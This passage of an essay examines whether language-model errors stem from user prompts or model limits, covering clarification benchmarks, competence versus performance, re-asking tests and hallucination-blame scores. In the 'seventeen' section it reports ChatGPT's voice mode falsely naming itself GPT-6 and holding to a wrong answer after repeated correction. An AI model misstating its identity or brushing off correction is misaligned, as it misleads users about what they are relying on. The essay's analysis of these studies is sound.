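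Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing", which may overstate what the models knew. Many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was a tendency to say yes. The instructions also told the models to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking questions. And the models were old, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Still, none of this easily explains a gap as large as the one between 60% and 5%. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that look helpful over questions, much as ordinary grading rewards a guess over "I don't know".

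The agents in AM-Bench asked for clarification more often, though still in a minority of runs. When instructions were incomplete, they asked in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs in three of the four harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Whether an agent asks therefore depends partly on the harness, which the user may never have thought about.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimated how much an answer would have helped with the formula

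estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

For each run, C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with complete instructions. F replaces J in every run where the agent asked, because it estimates how the agent would have done if it had known everything from the start.

| Problem with the request | Observed success | Estimated success if the user had answered |
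|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that isn't given a goal has an obvious reason to ask for one, and the estimated gain from asking is large. But if it isn't given the constraints, it has no sign that anything is missing, so it rarely asks and goes on to break them. The estimates are probably too high, because they assume that a late answer is as good as complete instructions at the start, and the experiments with split conversations suggest that it isn't.

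Asking more questions wouldn't always be an improvement. A chatbot that replied to every request with three questions would be tiresome, and some people would rather correct a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes benchmarks that penalize an agent for asking too much or failing to ask, and reports that models differ widely in how they handle this. So a user who switches models can't assume that the new one will ask for missing information.

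### The e's in "seventeen"

On September 13, 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". There are four, but ChatGPT answered three. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, described what followed. ChatGPT told Husk that it was running on GPT-6 and that this was "pretty much" the smartest model available. It spelled the word out letter by letter, including all four e's, and again said there were three. Husk corrected it repeatedly. After about the fifth spelling, ChatGPT replied "Alright" and went quiet, but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it said the number was still three.

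An OpenAI employee then explained on social media that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, rather than GPT-6. GPT-Live-1 could pass a question to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. Husk asked why the user's objections hadn't prompted it to pass the question on, and the employee called this a "good point".

The question is very well formed, and any literate adult can answer it, so the prompt wasn't defective. Typing it into a text chat with a reasoning model would probably have worked. The remaining issue is whether Husk or anyone else could have known that.

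Some of this was public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), published that July, explains that GPT-Live handles the conversation and delegates questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that executives acknowledged as a limitation that the earlier voice models hadn't sent questions to the company's best text models. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade*, which covered an earlier version, had warned readers that voice and text ran on different models. Willison (2026), who follows these products closely, had mostly stopped using the old voice mode because its model was too weak.

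A well-informed user could therefore have known that a voice conversation might not reach the best model, but not whether this particular question would. GPT-Live routes questions automatically, "behind the scenes" in OpenAI's words, and counting letters doesn't sound like a task that needs deeper reasoning. Users could choose between Instant, Medium and High reasoning, but in OpenAI's description of its tests, those settings determine which version of the background model is used, so they wouldn't help with a question that never reached it. Husk also took the obvious step of getting the product to name its model, but the name it gave was wrong.

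This case combines a wrong answer with a product fault, and the user's only possible mistake was choosing voice. The video is good evidence that people can't always tell which model they are judging. Landymore took it as a reminder that chatbots are as prone as ever to failing simple questions, but it doesn't support that well because GPT-6 never saw the question.

### The dispute over blame

Economist Writing Every Day's post on hallucination as user error was prompted by a similar disagreement. One of the blog's writers had co-written a paper on invented citations in economics, and a reader objected that it had tested only GPT-4o, which the reader considered so bad that they almost never used it. The post predicted that users whose chatbots hallucinate would be told they should have used a better model, written a better prompt, or never given a language model that task.

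The charge of user error is strongest for the last mistake, which the post compares to drilling a hole with a flat-head screwdriver. People had known for more than two years that general-purpose models invent citations. A lawyer who files one without looking it up is at fault however bad the model is, because checking citations is part of a lawyer's job. Focusing on user error is also practical, because a user can learn to check references or supply context immediately, while a better model may be months away.

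The charge that the user should have used a better model is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default at the time and avoiding it took some knowledge. It also isn't obvious which model is better for a careless user. In AM-Bench, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates of the five models when instructions were complete, but the lowest when instructions were incomplete. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a cheaper model, had the highest success rate with incomplete instructions. Someone who followed the usual advice and picked the model that does best on well-specified tasks could have gotten worse results.

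Landymore blames the companies and how they present their products. "How many users will be familiar with the hidden mechanisms" behind a chatbot, he asks, or know that their questions sometimes go to an inferior model? The strongest version of this argument doesn't require users to be blameless. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation. The company can change the routing once for all of them, or at least show which model is answering, but teaching that many people to work around the routing is hopeless. Treating every failure as a prompting mistake also gives the company less reason to fix anything.

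That argument is the stronger one for simple questions and for faults the user can't see. It is much weaker for a lawyer's unchecked citations, and for a missing instruction, because no interface can supply a fact that only the user knows.

So far there is little sign that users accept the blame. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students at one university about their experiences with hallucination. Students blamed prompts that were too long, incomplete or vague in only 4% of the 152 coded comments. When asked separately why models hallucinate, most students pointed to how models generate text, often mentioning that they predict likely words. Others imagined a kind of search engine that makes something up when its database has no answer, or argued that a model doesn't understand its own output. A smaller group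 blamed poor prompts.

The survey asked students about "hallucination", a word that already implies the model is at fault. More of them might have admitted their own mistakes if it had asked about "bad answers". The students also used the word very broadly. One complained that a model could answer "by filling in assumptions that you as the prompter have not included". Shoufan and Esmaeil count that as a problem with the model's response, but a developer might well blame an underspecified prompt.

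## When a model knows the answer but gets it wrong

A model can answer a complete, well-worded request incorrectly even when it is able to answer it correctly. The model may succeed on another try, in another format, or with more room for intermediate steps, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it can do, from its performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines should respect it, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

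*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) introduces the distinction between performance and competence with two students, one who does well on a test by cheating and one who knows the material but does badly because they are too anxious to think clearly. The paper then defines both terms in a way that doesn't depend on human knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

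Competence also has to generalize. A model that had memorized a huge table of sums couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. A general method of adding would count as competence, even if no human adds that way.

When a language model does well on a benchmark, researchers readily ask whether the questions were in its training data. Millière and Rathkopf argue that when a model does badly, researchers rarely ask whether something kept it from showing an ability it has. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failing a test of an ability always means the system lacks it. They suspect this mistake comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as people, but they don't think the bias toward treating models as people can be corrected with another bias.

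### Task demands

Developmental psychologists face the same problem with children, who often fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Babies of six to nine months can't talk yet, but they can look towards an object when someone names it. A test that required them to say the word would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to language models. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask for the number of the better one. Another is to compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. The first test also requires the model to interpret a question about language and reply in a particular format.

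Hu and Frank made a similar comparison for reasoning. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. In the more demanding test, the model had to write the answer, while in the other, the researchers only checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

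Models scored better when the task demands were lower, and the improvement was largest for smaller models and those with less training. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence of missing ability in a small model than in a large one.

Lowering a test's demands is different from making it easier. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand, because the model then has to interpret a story as well as calculate. Supplying answer options can lower the demands, but Hu and Frank warn that it can introduce its own distortions. Most users also want the model to do more than choose $1.50 over $3, since they don't have the right answer to offer as an option.

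Unequal demands can distort comparisons between models and people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which humans beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The humans got instructions, training and feedback, but the models got no introduction to the task. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the humans or better.

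Limited computation and interference can also hide an ability. Limiting a model's computation is like making a student do a problem mentally instead of on paper. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 can repeat an internal processing step many times before it answers. In one test, someone put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars, and the model had to work out which were too big. It favoured "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more. Interference affected a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of clock arithmetic. Answers it had memorized earlier made it do worse than it could on new sums until it lost them.

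It isn't always clear which demands are incidental. Some models do well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but worse when the puzzle uses a scrambled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do unreliably without a program to help. Millière and Rathkopf find that reply plausible, and it may be right. But a defender can explain almost any failure this way, by saying that the model has the ability being tested and lacks only a secondary one, and the distinction doesn't matter to someone who needs the puzzle solved.

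### Why success proves more than failure

The argument that a model's failure may be caused by the prompt is almost as old as prompting. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *GPT 3*, compared testing OpenAI's new model to giving a child an IQ test. A child is unlikely to ace the test by accident but can easily fail it on purpose, perhaps because they dislike the examiner. Gwern applied this to models under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". When people showed Gwern a task GPT-3 had failed, Gwern often found a prompt or setting that worked and concluded that "the failure was their own".

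*GPT-3*, a July 2020 blog post about generating fiction, also argued that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

Gwern gave two examples of such failures. GPT-3 scored below chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised the score above 70%. In a translation test, GPT-3 did worse with the ten examples that OpenAI's researchers put in the prompt than with only the labels "French:" and "English:", apparently because it treated the examples as a story to continue.

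Gwern went further and wrote that the question is "whether any prompt works". Taken literally, this means no model can fail, since a prompt can contain the answer. A model can also succeed by luck. If it picks at random between 9.11 and 9.9, it has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three tries. So success is good evidence of ability only if it happens more often than chance would explain, with a prompt that doesn't contain the solution.

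A prompt can make up for a missing ability without stating the answer. It may divide a problem into steps when finding the steps was the hard part, or give examples that teach the rule. One way to check is to ask whether the same help would let a system without the ability succeed. Lampinen's examples probably wouldn't, because a few nested sentences wouldn't teach English grammar to someone who didn't already know it.

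A prompt that fixes one failure can cause another. GPT-3 used to give serious answers to nonsense questions, and one popular remedy was a prompt that told it to answer such questions with "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tested a version that also allowed "I don't know". GPT-3 then treated some meaningful questions as nonsense and replied "I don't know" to many easy ones. A test of whether a prompt has revealed an ability therefore needs to include questions that the model already answered well with the original prompt.

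A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The evidence is much stronger if the model fails repeatedly across many fair prompts, with low task demands and plenty of room to reason. Researchers with access to the model's internals can go further. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's behaviour, about what information its internal activity contains, and about whether the model uses that information. Absence is more likely still if a small classifier can't recover the relevant information from the model's activity and changing that activity doesn't produce the right answer.

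Even this isn't proof, because the researcher may be looking for the wrong thing. A small model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello encoded the whole board. Researchers could recover the board with a simple linear classifier when they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", but not when they labelled them black and white. A classifier can also make the opposite error if it learns to solve the task itself, because it then produces information that the model never computed.

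Users rarely need proof that no prompt would work. After trying a good range of reasonable prompts, they can treat the failure as a capability gap and stop, even if a working prompt exists.

### Testing what a model knows

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to separate errors a model makes because it doesn't know the answer from errors it makes despite knowing it. They mainly studied small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, using two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

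First, they asked each question six times under a neutral prompt with three worked examples. The model chose the most probable token at each step for one answer and sampled the other five at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers matched the official one, they counted the model as knowing it. If none did, they counted it as not knowing. By this measure, the models knew roughly 66% of the TriviaQA answers and 31 to 35% of those in Natural Questions. They excluded the 3 to 5% of questions with mixed results from the later steps.

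A model that fails a question six times may still know the answer. If it had a one in five chance of answering correctly each time, it would still miss six independent tries in a row 26% of the time. However, if many questions were like that, far more of them would have had a mix of right and wrong answers. The larger worry, which Simhi and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model may encode a fact and consistently fail to state it.

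Next, they took only the questions a model knew and changed the prompt. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, and some imitated a hesitant or chatty person. Another contained typos and described a student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. The models now got between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions wrong. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, so the change of wording may not be the only cause of the errors.

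The project's first paper, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), included a harsher condition in which the prompt contained three questions with false answers. Under this condition, the models got 11 to 24% of known answers wrong. The team then tried instructing the models to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51% of the errors on questions whose answers the models knew, but only about 1 to 3% of the errors due to ignorance.

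This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but the instruction's content probably did little to fix the errors. It closely resembles the instructions to be truthful that had produced some of them, and other wordings worked just as well. If a model makes an error under one particular prompt, almost any change to the prompt might fix it.

*HACK* adds a check that doesn't depend on wording. It uses steering, which alters the numbers inside a model while it runs:

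E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is part of the model's internal state for a given question, F is the average state for correct answers, H is the average for wrong ones, and α sets the strength of the change. Steering moves the state away from the pattern that accompanies errors. It doesn't add facts, so it should help mainly where the model already encodes the answer. It reduced errors on questions the model knew the answer to by up to 22%, and other errors by less than 8%.

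That supports dividing the errors into two groups, but it doesn't show which group a particular error belongs to. Steering failed to correct at least 78% of the errors made despite knowledge, so an uncorrected error may belong to either group. The small improvement in the other group may mean that the models knew some of those answers.

### Certain and wrong

Simhi and colleagues also sorted errors by how certain the model was, which gives four categories:

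| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model doesn't know the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The team measured certainty from the model's probabilities, not from the text of its reply. They used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. An "informed hedging" error may therefore contain no hedge. Kim and colleagues, who judge confidence by the text, would call such an unhedged reply a confident error.

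Simhi and colleagues worry most about certainty misalignment, in which a model knows the right answer but is certain of a wrong one. It accounted for 9 to 43% of the errors models made despite knowing the right answer, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. At that rate, a model that knows 1,000 answers and gets 100 of them wrong under a new prompt would be certain of 9 to 43 of those wrong answers, or 0.9 to 4.3% of the answers it knows.

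These errors also tended to recur when the prompt changed. On Natural Questions, the errors Mistral made with certainty under two different prompts overlapped by about 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of its errors. But different models' errors overlapped little, even on questions both models knew, so a second model might catch many of the first one's mistakes.

A common safeguard makes a model abstain when its certainty is low. This worked well on errors overall but much less well on those a model makes despite knowing the answer, as one would expect, since it makes them with high certainty.

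All of these errors came from prompts that the researchers designed to produce them, and even the largest model tested, Gemma-2-27B, is small by current standards. So the percentages don't measure how often people encounter such errors in ordinary use.

### Two facts right and the comparison wrong

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in much stronger models, using a test that doesn't depend on odd prompts. They used Wikipedia profiles to find pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both, then added one fact that ruled out only one of them. The model being tested then had to choose between the two names.

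In the paper's example, a model must choose which important modern physicist "did not formulate" special relativity, Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein despite the "not" because he is so strongly associated with the theory.

Hu and colleagues asked the models 2,925 questions without letting them search the web. They also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. If a model answers both of these questions correctly but still picks the wrong person, it probably had the facts and failed to apply them.

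| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both facts were right | Share of wrong choices with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
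| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

With low thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 699 wrong choices. In 60.66% of them, or 424, it had answered both factual questions correctly. The last column shouldn't be read as a ranking. Gemini has the highest shares there but made the fewest errors. It knew both facts for over 97% of the questions, so few of its errors could come from ignorance. (Gemini also helped write the test, which may have given it an advantage.)

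Hu and colleagues point out that models got both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. That figure understates the role of ignorance, because one missing fact may be enough to cause a wrong choice. At low thinking, Claude got exactly one of the two facts wrong in about 38% of its errors. A lucky guess on a factual question could also make a model look better informed than it was. Still, every model made errors in every setting despite getting both facts right, and these errors are too common to dismiss as noise.

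More thinking greatly reduced these errors for Claude and DeepSeek, which fits the idea that limited computation can hide an ability. It made little difference for GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse.

When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, Claude's error rate at low thinking fell from 23.90% to 0.17%, and there were no errors in six of the eight settings. Answers to the separate questions show that the models often already knew the facts, so an error that disappears when a model is given a document was not necessarily caused by missing knowledge.

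Hu and colleagues explain the errors as shortcuts. In their model, a prompt activates two competing associations, one that leads to the right answer and one that leads to a tempting wrong one. Let f be how often an association appears in the training text, and c how strongly it points to its answer. Then, approximately,

P(wrong) / P(right) ≥ (f_wrong / f_right) × (c_wrong / c_right)

If the wrong association is much more common, the model gives the wrong answer. But the derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding fact. A more general version allows the prompt to have a limited effect on this balance.

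The data contradict the simplest form of this explanation, that models prefer famous people. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, and every model made fewer errors on those questions. Claude's error rate at low thinking was 17.4% on them and 34.2% on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts involve particular links, such as between a person and a prize. That is possible, but they couldn't see the training data to check.

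A second test included the deciding fact in each question. It was inspired by a puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Some answers in the answer key are debatable. In one question, payroll scans receipts and the toll agency needs the original, and the model must choose whether to give payroll the original toll receipt or a copy. The answer key requires a copy, but payroll could presumably scan the original and return it.

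### Two readings of simple failures

People disagree about whether failures like the car wash expose a general limit of language models. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* quotes an early argument that they do, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who considered GPT-2's mistakes "a clear sign" that it was time to consider different approaches. The post predicts that larger models will stop making such mistakes.

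*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* makes the argument about newer models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. Its author gave five models a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three grid and asked for the smallest number of moves. All five made illegal moves. GPT-4.5 presented its 30-move solution as the shortest, but an online solver found a 15-move solution.

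Such failures are surprising given everything else the models can do, and the post argues that this is why they matter. If so much training doesn't carry over to a puzzle that a child might solve, models probably won't handle really new problems. Companies could easily train them on sliding puzzles, but the author wouldn't count success after that as evidence that they can.

This argument reverses the usual rule that success is stronger evidence than failure. Its reason is fair, since a model trained on the exact task is like a student who cheats. But that applies only to tasks that companies have trained models for, so success on new problems should still count. Language models have since proved major theorems, which is hard to explain if they can't do any new reasoning. The narrower claim that success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones still holds.

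*A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies* proposes instead that models are poorly informed about their own abilities. They learn from text by people, nearly all of whom can see well, remember last week and use tools reliably. A model trained to continue such text will act as if it has the same abilities unless later training corrects this. The post compares this lack of self-knowledge to colour blindness, which people can have for years without noticing until they take a test for it. On this view, silly failures are "only very weak evidence" against language models in general, and developers will have to fix them one area at a time.

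A model's wrong picture of its own abilities explains some failures well. A person who can see the letters in a word has no reason to doubt a count, so human writing gives a model little reason to doubt one either. ChatGPT's voice mode was wrong about its own identity when it told Husk that it was GPT-6. But this explanation accounts for why a model doesn't hedge or use a tool better than it accounts for the wrong answer itself. It also doesn't obviously explain the errors about scientists, where the model could answer both factual questions without any special ability.

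Both readings predict that training on a particular failure will remove it, so a fixed failure doesn't favour either. They differ more over tasks that nobody has trained for. An accurate description of what models can and can't do, or a reminder to choose a method first, should often be enough if models are only misinformed, but shouldn't help much if the limit is general.

The sliding puzzle somewhat supports the second reading. When the author first asked how to solve such a puzzle in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm. Given the same pieces in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. The first message contained nothing about this particular puzzle, though it was a hint that the method mattered.

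## Asking again in other words as a test

A second attempt that comes with a hint, as Claude's did on the sliding puzzle, doesn't show what the model could have done with the original request. Kim and colleagues built a test that asks the question again in other words without adding hints, and used it to sort wrong answers into three kinds.

### Three labels for a wrong answer

The test takes one model, one question and its accepted answer. Let c₀ be the original prompt and V a set of other ways to ask the question. Each member of V combines a paraphrase that adds no hint, an instruction such as "Output only the answer", and a decoding setting such as a particular temperature. The reply to a prompt c, written r(c), is correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a wrong answer with no hedge.

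If the reply to c₀ is correct, there is no error to label. Otherwise the label depends on the replies to c₀ and to everything in V:

| Label | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable error | At least one reply is correct | ∃c: correct(r(c)) = 1 |
| Expressed uncertainty | No reply is correct, and at least one expresses uncertainty | ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0, and ∃c: uncertain(r(c)) = 1 |
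| Persistent error | No reply is correct, and none expresses uncertainty | ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0 and uncertain(r(c)) = 0 |

These labels describe how a model handles a question across many replies, not in any single one. A model that gives one right answer and 99 wrong ones has made a recoverable error. If it gives 99 confident wrong answers and says "I don't know" once, the label is expressed uncertainty, even if the user saw only one of the confident answers.

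### Why ten rewordings

In the full experiment, each question had 30 paraphrases, at least three instructions and five decoding settings, which makes 450 combinations. An AI model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked that they kept the meaning and gave no hints. They also measured whether a paraphrase made the right answer A more likely:

ΔI = log P(A | paraphrase) − log P(A | original question)

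A paraphrase that revealed the answer would have a clearly positive ΔI. The values centred near zero for both recoverable and persistent errors, so leaked information doesn't explain why some errors disappeared.

Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases of a question are enough, so others don't need to run 450 versions. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They recommend a temperature of zero or close to it, because decoding settings made little difference to the labels. Llama's replies matched word for word across settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. Ten paraphrases may not be enough for other data, so they also advise researchers to plot how the labels change with more paraphrases.

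The rate of persistent errors is only an upper bound on the share of questions the model can't answer. A larger set of rewordings may turn up a correct answer, which changes the label from persistent to recoverable, and later failures can't change it back. Repeated failure can be bad luck, as with Simhi and colleagues' six tries per question. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly under each rewording will fail on all of them about 60% of the time with ten rewordings and about 21% of the time with 30.

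### What the experiment found

Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The questions had short, unambiguous answers, and the models were given no documents to consult. The team labelled the errors twice, the second time with an added instruction for the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Share of errors, with ten paraphrases | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
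|---|---|---|---|
| Without permission to say "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| With permission | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Adding an instruction that permitted abstention to the three old ones removed the "persistent error" label from nearly nine in ten cases. A single "I don't know" under any of the four instructions is enough to change the label, so a model could still have given confident wrong answers under all three old ones. The result does show that the models could express doubt about most of these questions when a prompt invited it. Rates of persistent error from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies included such an instruction.

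The team also asked models for a confidence score from 0% to 100%, but this was less useful. The scores were consistently high for wrong answers and close to zero when the model said it didn't know, so they added little to the answers themselves.

The labels did predict which errors existing methods could correct. The next table covers the seven methods, out of 14, that estimate a model's uncertainty. The correction rate is the share of detected errors that a method turned into right answers.

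| Average over seven methods | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, without permission | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, with permission | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |
| Missed, without permission | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, with permission | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The gap in correction is large compared with the differences between methods, which had a standard deviation of about 7 or 8 points. The gap in detection is much less certain, because the methods' miss rates varied by 20 points or more. The methods were best at flagging replies that expressed uncertainty, so a detector can score well by catching errors a reader would have noticed anyway.

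Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors, while other methods corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors went uncorrected because the added material often lacks the particular fact the model was missing.

This result could be circular. If a persistent error is by definition one that no rewording fixes, then methods based on rewording will naturally fail to fix it. The team replies that the methods saw only the original prompt, and that the gap also appears in methods that never paraphrase. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that persistent errors may come from harder questions, on which any method would do worse. Which explanation is right hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether an easy fix is worth trying.

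### When a lucky guess passes

The more serious weakness is that one correct reply is enough to make an error "recoverable", and a model can be right by luck. If a guess is right with probability g, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of k rewordings succeeds is

1 − (1 − g)^k

| Chance that one guess is right | 3 rewordings | 10 rewordings | 30 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
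| 1 in 2 (a two-way choice) | 87.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 4 | 57.8% | 94.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 27.1% | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| 1 in 365 (a birthday) | 0.8% | 2.7% | 7.9% |

A model that answered the 9.11 question by tossing a coin would almost always be right at least once in ten rewordings, so a single correct answer doesn't show that the model can do the task. Counting the e's in "seventeen" isn't a much better test. A model that picked at random among three, four and five would have a 98% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

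Kim and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking for names, dates and the like, which are hard to guess blindly. But a model can also make an informed guess. On the questions they labelled recoverable, the median share of paraphrases that produced a correct answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model that had narrowed the answer to six candidates and picked one at random would also be right about 17% of the time. Such a model has some knowledge, but most people wouldn't say it knows the answer. The ΔI check can't settle whether a model is guessing, because it only tests whether the paraphrases leak the answer.

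It is better to count the successes and compare them with the guess rate. If s of k rewordings succeed, the probability that a guesser would do at least as well is

p = Σ C(k, i) × g^i × (1 − g)^(k − i), summed from i = s to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. For a two-way question, 15 correct out of 20 gives a p of about 0.02, which is reasonable evidence that the model is doing more than guessing. With only ten rewordings, eight correct gives 0.055 and nine gives 0.011, so ten is barely enough for this kind of question. For a birthday, even one correct answer in ten gives 0.027.

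A score far below the guess rate suggests that the model is following a stable wrong rule. Someone guessing at random would get a two-option question wrong ten times out of ten only about 0.1% of the time. The rule may have nothing to do with the subject. If the wrong option always came first, the model may just be choosing the first option, so half of the rewordings should reverse the order.

All these figures assume independent replies, which rewordings of one question rarely produce. Suppose 20 rewordings fall into four groups, and the model always gives the same answer within a group. A model that is guessing would then get all 20 right one time in 16, although the formula gives a chance of about one in a million. Asking about other pairs of numbers as well gives stronger evidence than only rewording the question about one pair.

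The re-ask test also depends on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly every time will be marked wrong on every rewording, and the result will look exactly like a persistent error.

### Two scores for dividing the blame

The re-ask test deals with one question and one model at a time. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) proposes two scores that compare hallucination rates across many questions, prompts and models. Prompt Sensitivity measures how the rate changes when the prompt varies and the model is fixed, and Model Variability measures how it changes across models given the same prompt.

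Prompt Sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ |H_i − H_avg|, over n prompts

Model Variability = (1/m) × Σ |H_j − H_avg|, over m models

H_i is the model's hallucination rate under prompt i, H_j is model j's rate under the fixed prompt, and H_avg is the average rate in each comparison. Each score is therefore the typical distance of the rates from their average.

Suppose one model hallucinates on 10%, 20% and 60% of questions under three prompts. These rates differ from their 30% average by 20, 10 and 30 points, so Prompt Sensitivity is 0.20. Suppose instead that three models get the same prompt and hallucinate on 20%, 25% and 30% of questions. These rates differ from their 25% average by 5, 0 and 5 points, so Model Variability is about 0.03.

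Anh-Hoang and colleagues call a score high if it is above the median for the models they tested, which was 0.079 for Prompt Sensitivity and 0.057 for Model Variability. The example has high Prompt Sensitivity and low Model Variability, so they would mainly blame the prompts. They would mainly blame the model if the pattern were reversed, and both the prompts and the model if both scores were high. If both scores are low, they call the hallucinations "unclassified" and suggest random noise as a possible cause.

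The scheme goes wrong in that last category. If every model fails on every question under every prompt, all the error rates are 100%, all the distances from the average are zero, and so are both scores. The scheme would then classify the most consistent failure possible as noise. Anh-Hoang and colleagues also suggest that when different models hallucinate consistently, the prompt is probably the cause, but models can also share a weakness, such as miscounting letters because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. Reporting the average error rate next to the two scores would help, because a high average with both scores near zero suggests a shared limitation or a wrong answer key.

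The median cutoffs are another problem, because about half of the models will score "high" even if the differences between them are tiny. Mistral 7B, at 0.078 and 0.053, falls just below both medians, so under the stated rule it should be unclassified, but the paper lists it as mixed.

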